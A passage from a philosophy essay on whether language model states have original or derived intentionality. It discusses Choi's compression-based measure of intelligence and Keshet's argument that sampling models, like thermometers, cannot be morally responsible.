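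A model's origin matters more when the question is what its states are about. If a state's function depends on its history, the fact that training rewarded prediction is evidence against the claim that a state has the function of tracking Paris itself, unless later training changed that function. The model's answers could still depend on that state.

### Does the distinction between original and derived still matter?

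The debate about language models has also revived an older one about borrowed intentionality. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) argues that the intelligence in Searle's Chinese room is in the rulebook. Someone had to understand Chinese to write the book, but it can then be used to answer questions its author never considered. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality for separate treatment.

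Choi measures a system's intelligence by the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its full description. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so it scores log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01, and a larger table scores lower. A procedure for multiplying numbers of any length has a fixed description, so its score rises without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system like this knows multiplication. Where there is a standard of correctness, meaning is just an arrangement of functions that produces correct outputs.

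This is a useful way to separate generalising from memorising, but it requires a standard of correctness and doesn't establish where that standard comes from. Consider a circuit whose output is 1 only when both its inputs are 1. It computes "and" if 1 stands for "true", but "or" if 1 stands for "false", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. Whether its answer is right depends on which of these it is supposed to compute. Choi's measure can show how well a system does a job once we know what the job is, but the distinction between original and derived intentionality is about what gives the system that job.

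*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) uses that distinction to argue that language models can't be morally responsible. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, Keshet says, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. He puts language models in the same category as the thermometer because, he argues, their training objective rewards matching patterns in text rather than truth, and picking words at random according to their probabilities doesn't commit the model to anything.

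But a thermometer that works perfectly can still show the wrong air temperature if it hangs in direct sunlight. Keshet also asks for more than original intentionality, because he requires a state to be meaningful for the system that has it. A frog's visual state may not meet that requirement, although on most theories that use functions it can be wrong about a fly without anyone having to interpret it. A language model's state might likewise be wrong about where a village is, if feedback from people with maps gave it the function of tracking the village's location. Keshet could accept this and still be right that the model isn't to blame when its answer sends someone to the wrong country.
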